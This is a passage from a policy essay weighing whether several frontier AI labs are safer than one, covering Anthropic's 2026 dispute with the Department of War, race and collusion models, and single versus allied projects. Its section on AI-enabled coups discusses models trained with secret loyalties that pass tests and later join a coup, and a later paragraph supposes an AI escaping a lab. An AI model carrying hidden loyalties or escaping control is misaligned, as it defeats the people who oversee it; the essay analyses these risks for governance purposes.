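Altman's April document assumes that other labs will exist. He writes that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone, and he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further. He also asks for more than access to AI. His first principle is that democratic processes, and not just AI labs, should make the key decisions about AI. This is the document's most demanding promise, but he doesn't specify which decisions OpenAI would hand over or who would make them. The Decoder questioned how this could work while AI labs put millions into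 political lobbying. The document doesn't argue for having several labs, but Altman was doing so on a podcast by the autumn, so the omission may not have been deliberate.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to step aside for a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, noticed that the new principles omit this promise. Desmarais also quoted a blog post from earlier that month in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and said the only solution was to share the technology broadly, so that nobody has the ring.

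The comparison is flawed because someone who lets a billion people use a ring still has it. People with access to a system can use it, but whoever controls it decides what it will do, who else may use it and when to withdraw it. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT overnight, restored it for paying customers after complaints, and retired it for good some months later. Anthropic likewise decided for itself who could use Mythos in April 2026. Its reasons may have been excellent, but the people who had to wait took no part in the decision.

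Access to a capable model still spreads some power, because people can use it to write software, contest a bill or start a business without asking anyone. But access would do little to restrain the lab if the lab kept a better model in-house or could cut off users who became a nuisance. A second provider makes access more secure because users can switch. An open-weight model makes it even more secure because its developer can't recall it.

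### When one lab is enough, and when every lab must act

How much extra labs help depends on how many labs have to do the right thing. Suppose each lab does so with probability 0.6, independently of the others. One lab is enough to disclose a danger, so disclosure fails only if every lab keeps quiet. The chance of disclosure is therefore 1 − 0.4², or 84%, with two labs and 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, with five.

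Adding labs makes disclosure more reliable but makes refusing a dangerous customer less reliable, because the customer needs only one lab to say yes. If each lab independently refuses 60% of the time, all of them refuse 36% of the time with two labs (0.6²) and 8% of the time with five (0.6⁵).

Real labs are not independent. They hire one another's staff, share investors and respond to the same news. Suppose that half the time they all face the same pressure and do the same thing, which is right with probability 0.6, and the other half they decide separately:

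| Number of labs | One is enough, independent | One is enough, partly correlated | All must act, independent | All must act, partly correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 72% | 36% | 48% |
| 3 | 94% | 77% | 22% | 41% |
| 5 | 99% | 79% | 8% | 34% |

Correlation moves every figure closer to 60%. Going from two labs to five now raises the chance that disclosure succeeds by only seven percentage points, instead of 15. If the labs always behaved alike, disclosure and refusal would each be as likely to succeed with five labs as with one.

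Rivalry can have the opposite effect. When one lab turns a customer away, the contract becomes more attractive to the others, so one lab's refusal may make the next lab less likely to refuse. Two labs that each refuse 60% of the time could then both refuse as little as 20% of the time. The 60% figure is invented, and labs surely differ, but the direction of these results doesn't depend on the exact number.

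### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Department of War

A real case of refusal came in early 2026, when Anthropic fell out with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*), and it had an agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

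In the autumn of 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei didn't, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would cut it off from the military and its contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. In a passage reposted in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other Claude as essential to national security.

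Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands on 26 February. Anthropic said the Department's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on either restriction, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later. Altman announced an agreement between OpenAI and the Department the same day. He said it included human responsibility for the use of force and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance, according to The Intercept (2026).

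Each party described the dispute differently. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law was written before AI could do so much with the data. It accepted that the Department makes military decisions and may choose its contractors. The government's lawyer told an appeals court that Anthropic was in effect demanding "an operational veto" over lawful uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She also said the software might contain restrictions the government didn't know about. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Department, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond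 the usage policy.

OpenAI claimed to have obtained the protections Anthropic wanted and more. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that lets the Department use the company's systems "for all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had rejected. As further safeguards, OpenAI would supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and check for itself that nobody crossed its red lines. OpenAI (2026) also said it had asked the Department to offer these terms to all AI companies.

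Two of OpenAI's three red lines were apparently the same demands that had ended Anthropic's deal, which Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* found perplexing. Most likely, the Department objected less to the limits than to a supplier writing them into the contract as exceptions to what the law allows. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about surveillance misleading at best, and The Intercept complained that the public had to take it on trust. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Department as a customer.

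Anthropic's refusal could deny the Department these uses only if every other capable lab refused too. The Department had already signed with xAI and was close to a deal with Google, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Common Dreams, so even OpenAI's support might not have been enough. But Claude was hard to replace. Hegseth had praised its "exquisite capabilities", the Department gave itself six months to stop using it, and on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. A refusal hurts the customer more when the refusing lab is ahead. If Anthropic had been the only frontier lab, it could have held out much more effectively, but if it had agreed, no lab would have resisted the Department.

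Disclosure worked better, and it needed only one lab. Because Anthropic objected in public, people learned what the Department of War was asking for, and OpenAI had to explain its own terms and publish part of its contract. Desmarais reported that some users left ChatGPT for Claude. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. None of this shows outsiders how the Department uses the models.

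The courts have since disagreed about whether the government may punish a lab for refusing. Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts, and it sued in both on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary ruling for Anthropic on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 27 August she decided the case in Anthropic's favour on nearly every claim. She found that the government had breached the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The law before her defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", a term that in her view did not describe Anthropic.

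The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other case. In April it declined to suspend the designation, and its order identified Anthropic's refusal as what prompted the designation, as reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law in this case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training a model to decline certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, as the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. The court did not dispute Lin's reading of the other law, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

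The two courts differ on why the Department acted and on what Anthropic could do. The majority thought the Department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. It also thought Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce its restrictions through training, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, and it cited tasks that Claude had refused to do for government users. Lin had found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. She traced the refusals the government complained of to a health agency using the ordinary commercial version. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed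 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that a contractor would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. If other labs draw that lesson, they will all be less willing to refuse. If each lab's probability of refusing fell from 0.6 to 0.4, two labs deciding independently would both refuse 16% of the time, and at least one would refuse 64% of the time. Even Lin's ruling leaves the Department free to buy from another lab.

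Many people would not want such refusals to succeed. Michael welcomed the September ruling because no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Voters can replace a president but not Amodei or Altman, and a veto over the armed forces would give a few executives a great deal of power. Anthropic's supporters can reply that declining to sell something is different from commanding an army, and that a government might use surveillance of citizens to avoid being replaced.

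### Could two labs stop competing without an agreement?

OpenAI and Anthropic behaved like rivals throughout the dispute, but two firms can also profit by holding back from competition. If they do this without an explicit agreement, for example by each keeping prices high as long as the other does, it is called tacit collusion. Tacit collusion is usually legal, because there is no agreement to prosecute.

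The standard model repeats the pricing game from the start of this section, so that firms can punish a rival for undercutting them. Suppose *n* identical firms can earn a total profit of 1 in each period if they all charge the monopoly price, which gives each of them 1/*n*. A firm that charges slightly less takes the whole profit of 1 for one period, but the others then cut their prices to cost forever, so it earns nothing afterward. The discount factor, δ, is how much a dollar of next period's profit is worth today. Keeping the monopoly price is worth (1/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + ...) to each firm, which equals 1/(*n*(1 − δ)). This is at least 1, the profit from undercutting, when δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*.

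Two firms can therefore sustain high prices if δ is at least 0.5, while five need at least 0.8, because each has a smaller share to lose and more of the market to gain by cutting its price. If firms can answer a price cut within a month, δ is close to 1, well above the threshold even for five firms. Collusion is possible in this model but not inevitable, because competing hard in every period is also a stable outcome.

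Frontier AI differs from the economic model of collusion in ways that mostly make collusion harder. Labs compete on capability at least as much as on price, and one lab can't see how fast another is training a new model in private. Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge for older capabilities. Most importantly, a lab may think that racing ahead could end the competition by giving it a lasting lead, in which case the threat of a later price war will hardly deter it.

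A chance that the game ends lowers the effective discount factor. Suppose a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, but there is a 40% chance each year that some breakthrough wipes out the present market. The effective factor is then 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54, which is just enough for two firms to sustain collusion but too low for three, who need 0.67. Growth raises the factor because firms have more future profit to protect. If profits in the surviving market grow by 50% a year, the factor rises to 0.81, which is enough for five firms. Reasonable guesses about breakthroughs and growth in AI therefore give opposite answers about whether three firms could collude.

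The labs show little sign so far of holding back on capability, since the lead has changed hands often. The rising price premium for closed models over open ones could reflect better products or weaker competition. The labs could more easily hold back in politics, where neither would lose customers to the other by staying quiet about a rule that protects them both. An open agreement to slow development would be different, because outsiders could see it and debate its terms.

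### AI-enabled coups

A second lab would matter most if somebody tried to use AI to seize a state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025). Coups have always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and enough of them can stop a coup by refusing. Sufficiently capable AI could do their jobs, so a very small group, or even one person, might succeed without them. The argument is about future systems and can't be tested against precedent, but each step is fairly specific, and a second lab would help counter some steps more than others.

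A second leading lab would help least against a head of government who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. He needs just one willing supplier, so the labs can stop him only if they all refuse. A lab could still warn the public about what he had asked for, but the warning would help only if someone outside his control could act on it.

The danger could also come from inside a lab, whose head might train secret loyalties into the AI systems it sells, so that military robots pass every test and later take part in a coup. To reduce this risk, the paper recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Suppose each lab has a 5% chance of having built in secret loyalties. With a single supplier, the chance that the whole force is disloyal is 5%. If two independent suppliers provide half each, that chance falls to 0.25%, but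 the chance that exactly one half is disloyal is 9.5%. Splitting the contract therefore greatly reduces the risk if a coup needs nearly the whole force, but increases it if half is enough. The second lab could also search the first one's models for hidden loyalties, if the government gave it access.

A second lab seems most useful against the remaining route, a coup by a few senior people with exclusive access to superhuman AI. If another lab has similar systems, the government could use them to find the plot and defend itself. This would probably deter a plotter who expected the second lab to notice in time and help the government.

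None of that is certain, because the two labs might look equal in public while one is months ahead in private. Hacking or weapons design might also favour the attacker so strongly that a defender with an equally good model still loses. And the head of the second lab would decide whether to rescue the government or bargain with it.

The two labs must also be independent of whoever is attempting the coup. OpenAI and Anthropic are under the same government, and Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows that officials have considered compelling a lab to supply its model on their terms. A president who could compel both would face no rival lab at home. The paper therefore also recommends protections inside the labs and the government, including rules against using AI for a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the most capable systems with several parties so that no one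 can direct them alone.

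## Would fewer labs make a catastrophe less likely?

A second leading lab may restrain the first, but it could also cause a catastrophic accident itself. If one lab has a 5% chance of disastrously losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of four such labs does so is 18.5% (1 − 0.95⁴), assuming that one lab's failure doesn't depend on another's. For the four together to be as safe as the single lab, each would have to cut its own risk to about 1.3% while hurrying to keep the others from beating it.

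The formal models concentrate on the hurry, since how much caution a lab gives up depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

### When caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, set at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which it does with probability 1 − *s*; otherwise it works.

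A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a working AI, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The ceiling µ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a mediocre team can take the lead by dropping its precautions.

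Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team's expected payoff rises by ε*se*/µ. But its AI is also more likely to fail if it wins, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/*n*. No team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

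With µ and *e* both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, while five run a 60% risk. The number of teams affects the risk only through the product *en*, so mergers that halve the number of teams leave the risk unchanged if they double the enmity between those that remain.

Teams usually take more risks when they know more. If each knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut safety to stay in contention. If they all know everyone's capability, the best team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second-best team. With a lead of Δ it chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if that is above 1. This is the highest level at which the second team would rather lose than take even more risk to overtake it. The paper's formulas give these risks at an enmity of 1, first for two teams and then for five:

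| What each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50%, 80% | 0%, 60% | 0%, 0% |
| Its own capability | 67%, 83% | 33%, 67% | 2.1%, 1.6% |
| Every team's capability | 67%, 83% | 42%, 67% | 12%, 27% |

Adding teams makes the race safer in only one of the nine cases. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against four others. At this level of enmity, a race with five teams becomes safer than one with two once µ passes about 7.3. By then the risk has fallen to about 2.5%, so adding teams helps only when the risk is already low.

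In this model, the "fog of war" that Altman complains about makes teams more careful, because a leader that can see a rival close behind has a stronger reason to skimp on safety. But the teams in the model can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

In this model, a lone team would take full precautions because being careful can't make it lose to a rival. Real monopolists can be careless, impatient or badly run, and they can misuse a system that works perfectly. The model therefore measures only the danger that rivalry adds, and it can't be used to show that a single lab would be safe.

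### A shared hazard and a private prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) replaces the single finish line with a dangerous period lasting months. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute between customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research, which Gan fixes at 5%. Installed compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do.

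Gan calls the chance of a catastrophe in a given month the hazard. It is higher when models are more capable and when they are improving quickly, and it falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability to about 36% of what it would have been. If labs go slower, they therefore reach each level with more safety knowledge, but they also spend longer there.

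A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. If no catastrophe happens, one lab wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's chances. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three were level.

Gan then asks how much an extra month of delay would have to reduce the hazard before a lab would accept it. If one rule binds every lab, the labs together lose only a month's interest on their future profits, which Gan puts at 0.25%, so they should wait whenever a month's delay removes more hazard than that. A lab that decides alone has a much higher threshold of *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the interest rate, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds. With three labs,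 the threshold is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

The first term is higher than *r* because a lab weighs only the loss of its own stake, though an accident would destroy its rivals' stakes too. The second term exists because a lab that gets ahead takes the prize from another lab, which is worth a lot to the winner but adds nothing for the industry as a whole.

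| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| The same, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing, with κ halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |

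In the main version of the model, a fixed total hazard is divided among the labs, so an extra lab adds no hazard of its own. The rise from 53% to 75% to 81% comes entirely from labs rushing. In another version, each lab brings its own hazard. Each lab may then do less research as the number of labs grows, but in the cases Gan calculated, the total risk still increases with every added lab, from one to five.

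By the same formula, a single lab, like an industry under a common rule, has a threshold of *r*, so its risk would be about 6%. Most of the danger therefore comes from adding a second lab. In the simplest model of price competition, adding a second firm also gives customers all the benefit of competition, so this step does the most both to limit a monopolist's power and to start a race.

A safety requirement alone lowers the risk much less than a common rule on speed. If every racing lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety, the risk falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. The labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, which leaves nothing for customers. A common rule on speed lowers the risk to 5.8% by itself and to 4.1% with the safety requirement. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026 to have a limited effect, since its signatories promised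 safety controls and audits but made no commitment on speed.

### How much the numbers can bear

All these percentages depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75.0% is itself an input, which Gan took, along with the 18 months and the number of labs, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence soon and considers it very dangerous. He also assumed that the three labs spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows what would follow if labs raced this hard, but it isn't evidence that they do.

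If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, so the gap between the risks with and without the rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the starting risk is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes three labs race at the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed race, so one would expect his figure to be higher, but a reader who accepts the survey estimates can't conclude much from his main results.

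The labs in the model also attach no value to customers, so when four of them race, they sell nothing and spend 95% of their compute on capability research and 5% on safety. Real labs need revenue or investors to pay for their chips, which should slow them down. The common rule is just as extreme, since it would hold capability research to 0.06% of compute for nearly six years. If governments would tolerate only a year's delay, the risk would be 47%, not much lower than with two racing labs.

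Waiting is valuable only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. If it makes none, delay only prolongs people's exposure to dangerous systems, and in Gan's calibration neither racing labs nor labs following a common rule would slow down. The case for fewer labs is therefore weaker if more time is unlikely to make AI safer.

Halving κ while keeping all three labs lowers the risk to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than removing one lab would bring. A head start matters less when customers can easily switch to a better model later, and many businesses already pay more than one lab. If that continues, three labs might race no harder than two would in a market where the winner keeps its customers.

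### Would openness remove the hurry?

In Gan's model, full openness reduces average research to 0.06%, the same level as under a common rule. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all the labs work from a single frontier, so none can get ahead and moving faster earns no reward. Each lab's research also brings forward the danger and the rewards for everyone in the same proportion, so each lab has the same reason to slow down as the industry as a whole.

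Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this, but they were considering labs that learn how close their rivals are without obtaining their rivals' methods. A lab that knows a competitor is a month behind has a reason to hurry, but it would have no lead to defend if it gave the competitor everything.

Real publication falls well short of Gan's version. A lab that publishes after three months still has a three-month head start, which brings back some of the contest. Foreign rivals can also read published research. The industry has also been moving away from open publication. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported that companies are keeping research private that they might once have shared.

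Every lab in the model also fears a catastrophe equally. Openness removes the motive to race among labs that would all rather be careful, but a developer who fears a catastrophe less, like the careless one in Scott Alexander's 2015 essay, would use published research to go faster.

### Did OpenAI's founding end a safer plan?

If most of the danger comes from adding a second lab, founding OpenAI may have been a serious mistake. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, has made roughly this claim. Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google* describes a clip that circulated in June 2025, in which he said Demis Hassabis had planned to build AGI first and then use the lead to work on safety. Kokotajlo said Musk, Altman and Sutskever did not trust Hassabis with that much power, and that they "torpedoed" the plan by founding OpenAI.

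Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years after these events, and the emails he refers to come from the founders' side. They are good evidence that the founders distrusted Hassabis but very weak evidence of what he intended.

Some evidence from DeepMind's side supports him. In a 2022 interview for DeepMind's podcast, Hassabis said that in a grey zone before AGI, it might be best to pause improving the systems and analyse them in detail, perhaps even proving things about them mathematically. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, safety was a formal condition of DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014. Hassabis also told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI but failing as its steward. Scene Wiki's *Demis Hassabis* reprints a blog post from early 2026 that says he had informally agreed, in principle,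 to pause if every other AI company did.

These accounts are either second-hand or come from a man with good reason to want to seem responsible, but they are fairly consistent. They don't all blame OpenAI, though, as the summary of Mallaby's interview attributes the difficulty of slowing down to the race with China.

The plan could work only if DeepMind controlled Google's pace, and it probably didn't. Google ran a separate AI group, Google Brain, until it merged it with DeepMind in 2023, as the host of the podcast Decoder recalled in an interview with Hassabis. Google researchers outside DeepMind invented the transformer and published it for anyone to use. DeepMind also spent years negotiating for more independence from its parent company, but *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that it had failed.

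Other competitors would also have had to stay out of the field. Facebook had an AI laboratory before OpenAI existed, and Chinese companies were hiring in the same field. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that once one group gains an advantage from a new technology, competition usually forces the others, eventually, to adopt it or lose their resources to that group. A well-funded rival would probably have appeared within a few years of the first impressive language models, whoever built them.

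A delay of a few years might still have mattered. Google kept its PaLM model in-house in 2022 and began to hurry only after ChatGPT succeeded. It may have held back more to protect its search business than to protect the public, and it was still training larger models, but it was in less of a rush without a close competitor. OpenAI's founding therefore seems to have made the race start sooner rather than caused it. Whether Google would have used the extra time for safety depends on its managers as much as on Hassabis.

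The plan also relied on one person staying in charge. Fortune reported that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026. He might have stayed on if DeepMind had had no rivals, but people who would have trusted DeepMind because of him would now be trusting his successors.

DeepMind's caution could not have achieved much either once competitors existed. When one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the pace a common rule would set, the other two only cut their research from 50% of compute to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

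According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo now argues for a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down, with radical transparency and wide access to AI. He doesn't conclude that one trusted lab should lead.

### One company, one country or an alliance

A frontier with a single leader could take several forms. One company might get well ahead of the rest, as OpenAI's founders feared DeepMind would. A government might combine its country's labs into a national project, much as the United States brought physicists together in the Manhattan Project. Or several governments might run a project together with companies.

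Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues for a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. His model is the programme that built the F-35 fighter, which the United States led and its allies helped to pay for. He admits that it became notorious for delays and overspending. The project would begin with one training run and grow if that went well. Governments would not ban private frontier models. They would let the project buy the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively, and leave older ones to everyone else. He ranks three kinds of project from 1 (best) to 3 (worst):

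| Property | Private companies | National project | US-led alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are Belfield's own judgements, and he hopes to contribute to the debate. His private option is the present arrangement, with several companies. A single company with a long lead would have less reason to rush but would be easier to misuse. Even on his ranking, a national project is worse than private companies on four of the seven properties.

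*Security.* Companies have been the easiest to steal from. In 2024 none of them met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which would probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff. Stopping a determined state takes the fourth or fifth. *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027* reports that security experts at the labs have told Kokotajlo that Chinese intelligence has probably penetrated the labs already, and that the measures that might work would slow the labs down against competitors. A company without close competitors could adopt those measures without losing its lead, though it might not bother.

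A national project could impose military secrecy, with intrusive vetting, windowless rooms and no personal phones, if researchers would accept these conditions. An alliance would give spies more people to recruit. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, came to the Manhattan Project from Britain, but several Americans spied on it too. Belfield would keep the computers in the United States under American guard.

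Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) expresses less confidence that combining labs makes theft harder. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also attract earlier and more serious attacks. The government could instead require strong security at several labs and help them provide it.

*Pace.* A company far ahead could slow down without losing customers, if its owners agreed. A national project would have no domestic rivals, and by pooling every lab's compute it might gain a lead over China large enough to pause later, when caution matters most. The project might also progress more slowly, because large government projects are bureaucratic and fewer labs produce fewer ideas. But a president who had justified it as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop halfway. Belfield thinks an alliance would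 have the clearest lead, since its members make nearly all the advanced chips, and would be best able to take its time.

*Accountability and abuse.* A dominant company would answer to its owners, though its decisions would affect everyone. A national project would answer to an elected government, but perhaps only to a small part of it. President Roosevelt's administration hid the Manhattan Project's budget from the vice president, most of the Cabinet and nearly all of Congress. Forethought argues that a single project would also make an AI-enabled coup easier, because the project would work more closely with the president and fewer outside experts could recognise and expose wrongdoing.

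Allies and companies would demand information before paying for a joint project, and a leader could hardly persuade them all in secret to launch a surprise attack. Belfield expects this to reassure China. But he also expects the American government to make the decisions, with the others free to complain or leave. A country that left would lose access to the best AI, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for their defence. These three would have the most influence before they joined, while the project still needed their factories.

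Belfield concedes that his plan would concentrate power further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", but answers that rising costs are already concentrating the frontier among a few developers. That was a reasonable expectation in 2024, but at the end of 2026 three or four American labs are still close competitors, so cost alone hasn't forced them to combine.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, because of the power it would concentrate. It is very uncertain about this, and thinks designing either arrangement well matters more than which one is chosen. A single project could, for instance, train and test the largest models and let many companies adapt and sell them. But whoever ran the project could abandon such safeguards without losing business to a competitor.

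The conclusion depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Forethought puts the risk of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10%. At that level, it makes sense to worry most about who controls the project. Someone who believes the 75% figure in Gan's baseline would accept a great deal of concentrated power to reduce that risk.

None of these projects would include China. Belfield thinks the risk of espionage makes a joint Chinese-American project neither feasible nor desirable. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of papers that Forethought describes as unfinished, examines governments developing AGI together. A project that all the major powers joined would end the race between them, but no independent power could then correct it if it went wrong, which was Bostrom's main worry about a singleton.

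### What several labs can do for safety

The best safety argument for having several labs is that nobody knows which method of keeping a very capable AI under control will work. Suppose four labs each try a different method with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one method works is 76% (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a single project that commits to one method. For this to make the world safer, the labs must share what they learn about safety, recognise the method that works, and all adopt it in time. If they don't, and any one failure is fatal, all four methods have to work, which has a 0.8% chance (0.3⁴).

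A single project could run four teams internally, but the same managers would choose between them and might drop an unfashionable approach early. Anthropic's founders were able to leave OpenAI and try their own ideas. Researchers who disagreed with the only project would have nowhere else to build a frontier model. However, today's leading labs train similar kinds of model by similar methods and hire one another's staff, so a flaw in one lab's approach may well be present in the others.

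Rival labs can also check one another's work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. They may publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and they may build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. A government inspectorate could check a single project's work, but would need inspectors who understood frontier models and did not depend on that project for their careers.

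Having several labs also means that if one collapses, is captured or has its system stolen, others still have a comparable one. The value of this depends on the kind of accident. If an AI escapes from one lab and does serious but limited damage, the other labs can help contain it and learn from the mistake. The calculations above leave this out because they assume that a catastrophe at one lab is fatal for everyone. If real accidents are like that, additional labs can't help with defense and only add places where an accident could start.

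Merging the American labs would also not end the race with other countries. Forethought expects that China would respond to a single Western project by combining its own labs and trying harder to steal the West's models. The no-information formula of Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the resulting risk. With µ at 1, five labs with an enmity of 0.5 run a 60% risk of disaster. Two national projects with an enmity of 1, meaning that each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, would still run a 50% risk.

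## Which policies would keep several labs at the frontier?

A government that wants several frontier labs has to stop the existing ones from merging or collapsing and leave room for new ones. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists four chokepoints where large technology companies can hold back newcomers: computing resources, data, access to models, and the channels through which products reach customers. It recommends more competition among compute providers, a level playing field for developers of models and applications, and open distribution channels.

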